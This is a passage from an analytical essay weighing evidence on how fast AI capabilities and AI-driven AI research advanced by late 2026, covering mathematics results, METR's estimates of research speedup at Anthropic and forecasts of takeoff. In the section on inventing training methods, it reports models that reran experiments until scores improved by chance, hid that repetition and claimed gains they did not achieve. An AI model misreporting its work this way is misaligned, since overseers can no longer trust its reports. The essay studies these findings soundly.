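A gradual improvement in AI could have produced this burst of results. A proof is either complete or useless for settling a problem, and Lean makes it possible to pick out one correct proof from thousands of failures. Suppose a company sets 10,000 independent agents to work on a problem:

| Chance that one agent succeeds | Chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds |
|---|---|
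| 1 in 100,000 | About 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

Real agents share their ideas and their blind spots, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, if each agent's chances improved a hundredfold over a year or so, famous problems could start to be solved within a few months of each other. On this reading, what happened in 2026 was a threshold effect, as with the first flights across the Atlantic. Weaker results also came first. AlphaEvolve made small improvements in 2025, and the Claude model that reached 67.2% came about three months before the proof of the full hypothesis.

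The other reading is based on the results themselves. AI Impacts' answer to the "starting high" argument implies that if AI started high in research mathematics, some broader measure with a longer history would jump, and two such measures did. The precursors were only months older than the breakthroughs and much less important, as Yudkowsky would have expected. For example, a proof for two-thirds of the zeros did not settle the hypothesis.

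Forecasters were also badly surprised. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem, after Navier–Stokes, would be solved by the end of 2026, and that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Williams noted that the ability to solve it may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming, and Cotra had found in her August review that AI was much closer to her forecasts in other areas.

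It is also hard to say how much of the advance is due to AI alone. Alpöge had spent years preparing to work on the Riemann hypothesis, whereas most of OpenAI's October results needed only one prompt. A human proof might also have been close. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, though readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

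### Verdict on the capability claim, mathematics

Mathematics provides modest evidence against the claim that AI capabilities would improve gradually. Two long-standing records that specialists had worked on each jumped in a single step by more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. By AI Impacts' standard, even one such jump in AI matters, although it is debatable whether a record in number theory measures AI progress.

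The evidence is no stronger than that because tests of the AI systems themselves show fast progress without a clear break, and because human ideas have improved mathematical records just as abruptly. Most of these problems also have little commercial value. The 3-SAT algorithm comes closest to an exception. Christiano had said that an algorithm of this kind would change his view a little if it mattered economically, but it is still unclear whether this one is fast enough on problems of practical size.

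The olympiad bet gives Yudkowsky one bit of credit as a forecaster. It is much weaker evidence about takeoff, because AI scores rose steadily until they reached gold.

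## AI that speeds up AI research

Both sides of the debate expected AI to improve AI, but they disagreed about how long it would stay mediocre at it. Christiano expected this stage to last years, while Yudkowsky thought it might last a month or an hour. This disagreement matters most for the years ahead, because a short mediocre stage could end a long run of gradual progress with very little warning.

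### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky (2021) objected that feedback loops do not behave as Christiano described, and gave the example of a nuclear pile. The pile's multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. If *k* is 0.999, one neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 neutrons, including itself, before the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.001, one neutron becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 generations (1.001^10,000), and the number keeps growing until something outside the reaction stops it.

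However, the example is little help in predicting timing. With a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles every 693 generations, which is fast in a pile only because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. In AI research, a generation is the time needed to find an improvement, test it and build it into the next system, which has usually taken weeks or months.

Yudkowsky based his timing on human history. People needed about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is very short on an evolutionary timescale. Christiano told Yudkowsky that AI should overtake human researchers when it can improve AI about as fast as they can. If people take a year to double AI's abilities, he saw no reason why AI would take over the work only once it could double them in ten seconds. He expected AI's impact to take about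 a year to double, rather than weeks, when AI overtook human researchers.

### When returns speed up or fade

A simple model from the economics of research shows what plays the part of the multiplication factor. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much it can do with a fixed amount of computing power, and let *E* be the effort that goes into research. The growth rate of *A* is then

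*g* = *c* · *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

where *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling *A* also doubles the research effort those chips can supply. Replacing *E* with *A* gives

*g* = *c* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

The ratio *λ*/*β* corresponds to the multiplication factor. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if the ratio is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

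| *λ* − *β* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half | 1 year |
| 0.1 | 93% | 3.7 years |
| 0 | The same | 5 years |
| −0.1 | 107% | 7 years |
| −1 | Twice | Over 500 years |

Christiano's example of one doubling in six months and the next in three fits the top row. Ten doublings are a thousandfold improvement, so even his scenario becomes extremely fast once AI does the research. But values just above and just below zero give similar results for several years, so if AI research crossed zero slowly, people would notice little change at first.

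Nobody has measured *λ* and *β* well enough to say which row applies. The model also leaves out experiments, which need computing power too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes, without testing it, that better methods depend on spending on computing power. If so, software cannot improve at a runaway pace without more chips, and a shortage of chips would slow the whole loop.

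### Signs that the mediocre stage has begun

AI already does much of the engineering in AI research. Claude wrote only a few percent of the code Anthropic added to its software before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80%, and in the second quarter of that year the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

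METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that producing eight times as much code might multiply research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that output depends equally on coding and everything else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

Claude has also become good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to make the training code for a small AI system run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by a factor of about 3 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up by a factor of about 52 in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to speed it up by a factor of 4.

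In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and Anthropic found that the result did not carry over cleanly to its large models.

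OpenAI has described similar work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol post-trained Luna after receiving a fairly vague request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) nevertheless rated Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Do the tools make people faster?

In an early trial outside the AI laboratories in 2025, METR found that experienced programmers working on open-source software took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

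METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but the data were unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR (2026) also noted that it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and that it could not reliably measure some people's working time. In *METR’s developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) warned against treating the trial as proof of an 18% improvement, as some posts had done. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR still thought newer models were probably speeding programmers up.

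People's own estimates are higher. In a survey by METR (2026), the typical respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The 2025 trial is a good reason to discount such estimates, because its programmers were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

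### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI's total effect on the speed of AI research comes from METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

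Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of general ability were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If progress doubled in speed and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's added help. That added help therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). AI's full effect could be larger,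 because it was already helping somewhat during the earlier period.

This is close to Christiano's marker for the middle of the process, when people and AI together make progress twice as fast. But he meant progress across the whole field, and METR studied one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking much of METR's reasoning.

In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version described a speedup above that factor as plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was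 low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What AI researchers still cannot do

AI is much worse at inventing methods than at carrying them out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a better way to train language models after the initial training stage. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models tested had seen the paper that introduced this method.

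GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Correcting for time lowers the figure to 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, though its write-up reported one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got better scores by chance, and they hid or played down the repetition in their write-ups. A person therefore had to check everything, which removes part of the benefit of using AI.

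Newer models had probably seen the human method during training but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding that method, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several failed experiments. This suggests that a lack of original ideas was not the only problem.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days to answer each one, with $3,000 for using the model and more money for experiments. The agent did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission, and gave overall scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

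The agent proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours. It used less than half of its model-usage budget. When AI reviewers pointed out serious faults, it usually added caveats instead of changing the research. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, which could have biased them, but a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

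A newer test gave a similar result. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November that five models all fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research problems, with 12 hours for each.

Agents have done better in fields that rely more on theory. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks the agents produced more results in optimisation and physical science than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They cautioned that a failure shows only what one model could do on one date. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were no longer the strongest models by December 2026.

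### How much there is to gain from better methods

Automated research would not matter much if most AI progress came from buying more chips. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in what models can do, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some of the strongest, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, at most about three times as many as xAI's Grok-2 used in 2024. On Ho and colleagues' scale, tripling computation adds only about half a year of progress at the pre-2024 rate, so better methods and data must have supplied most of the improvement.

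Estimates of how quickly methods improve vary widely. They measure how much less computation developers need each year to reach the same ability.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computation | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|
| Older estimate for 2012 to 2023, mainly the first stage of training | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Rival estimate for 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

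MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest range. It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, even if models trained with more compute had reached that level earlier. Catching up is probably easier than reaching a new level, because developers can copy known methods and train on the stronger model's answers.

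These rates show how valuable an automated researcher could be. But people still directed the work that produced them, so Kaplan's statement does not contradict the failures that Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. found. AI could also speed up research considerably without having great ideas. Anthropic argued that major new ideas come years apart, and that most progress between them comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It said Claude already does this well.

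### Why a smooth past does not rule out a sharp rise

As with economic output, AI's contribution to research could grow steadily for years without much effect on the total. Suppose people supply 100 units of research effort and AI supplies one, doubling every four months. After a year AI supplies eight, and the total has risen by only 7%. Two years later, still doubling at the same rate, AI supplies 512, and the total is nearly six times as large. Almost all the effort in the first year is human, so that year's record is weak evidence about whether returns will grow or shrink once AI does the research.

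Automating the last human tasks could have a similar effect. If AI does its share of the work almost instantly, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 divided by the share that people still do. It is twofold when people do half the work, tenfold when they do 10% and a hundredfold when they do 1%. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% could therefore make research ten times faster. Waiting for experiments limits this effect. If it takes up half the time, even perfect AI researchers can only double the pace unless they find ways to use fewer or quicker experiments.

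Some measurements would give warning of a sharp rise:

| What to measure | Late 2026 | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up AI progress | About 1.7-fold at Anthropic, by a rough estimate | The next doubling of the pace takes much less time than the last |
| Inventing a training method | 15% of a human method's gain | An AI matches a method it has never seen |
| Open-ended research | Two clear rejections | The original authors regularly accept an AI's answer to their question |
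| Work left to people | Mainly choosing problems and judging results | People's share falls from about 10% to 1% while research keeps speeding up |

The first measurement is the most direct, but it needs several readings. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* showed how much the result can depend on one model. Progress on Anthropic's index became 1.86 times as fast with the release of Mythos Preview when counted from Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast when counted from Opus 4.6, which was released two months before Mythos Preview. Todd considered whether a feedback loop explained this jump but doubted it.

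AI is already improving somewhat at judgment, the work that people still do. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how each session had ended, picked the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had chosen moments when people made bad decisions, so the scores do not show that AI has better judgment than researchers.

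The public would see most of these signs late. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the newest was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2. The regular public figures that Anthropic proposed would help, and would also cover how well people oversee AI agents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested going further by using training loss to set limits. Each company would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue.

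### How long forecasters expect the takeoff to last

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, starting in 2029, according to the AI Futures Project. The median for Eli Lifland, who worked with him on *AI 2027*, was about two years, starting in the early 2030s. The original scenario had placed the whole process in 2027.

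These forecasts are much closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's month or hour, though the forecast periods begin at full automation of coding, which is later than the mediocre stage Christiano started from. On Kokotajlo's dates, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, about four years after early 2026, when AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code. Progress in the last year would still be extremely fast, as in Christiano's example.

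The forecasts may already be out of date. When they appeared, the AI Futures Project thought AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted. That prediction was a 1.9-fold speedup by the end of 2026, and the rough figure for Anthropic in October is not far below it, at 1.7.

### Verdict on the feedback claim

Strong evidence supports the first half of the feedback claim, that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. AI writes most of the code at a leading laboratory and has probably sped up progress there, but it failed when researchers asked it to invent a method or finish an open-ended study.

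Support for the second half, that this stage would last years, is only moderate so far. Counting from the release of Claude Code in February 2025, the stage has lasted 22 months. But METR thought that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so AI may have clearly driven progress for less than a year. Both periods are longer than the month Yudkowsky suggested. He could reply that language models are not the kind of system he had in mind, and that the month should be counted from when such a system appears. The claim would fail if today's models are the right kind and, within a few weeks, they went from being weak at original research to outdoing the whole field.
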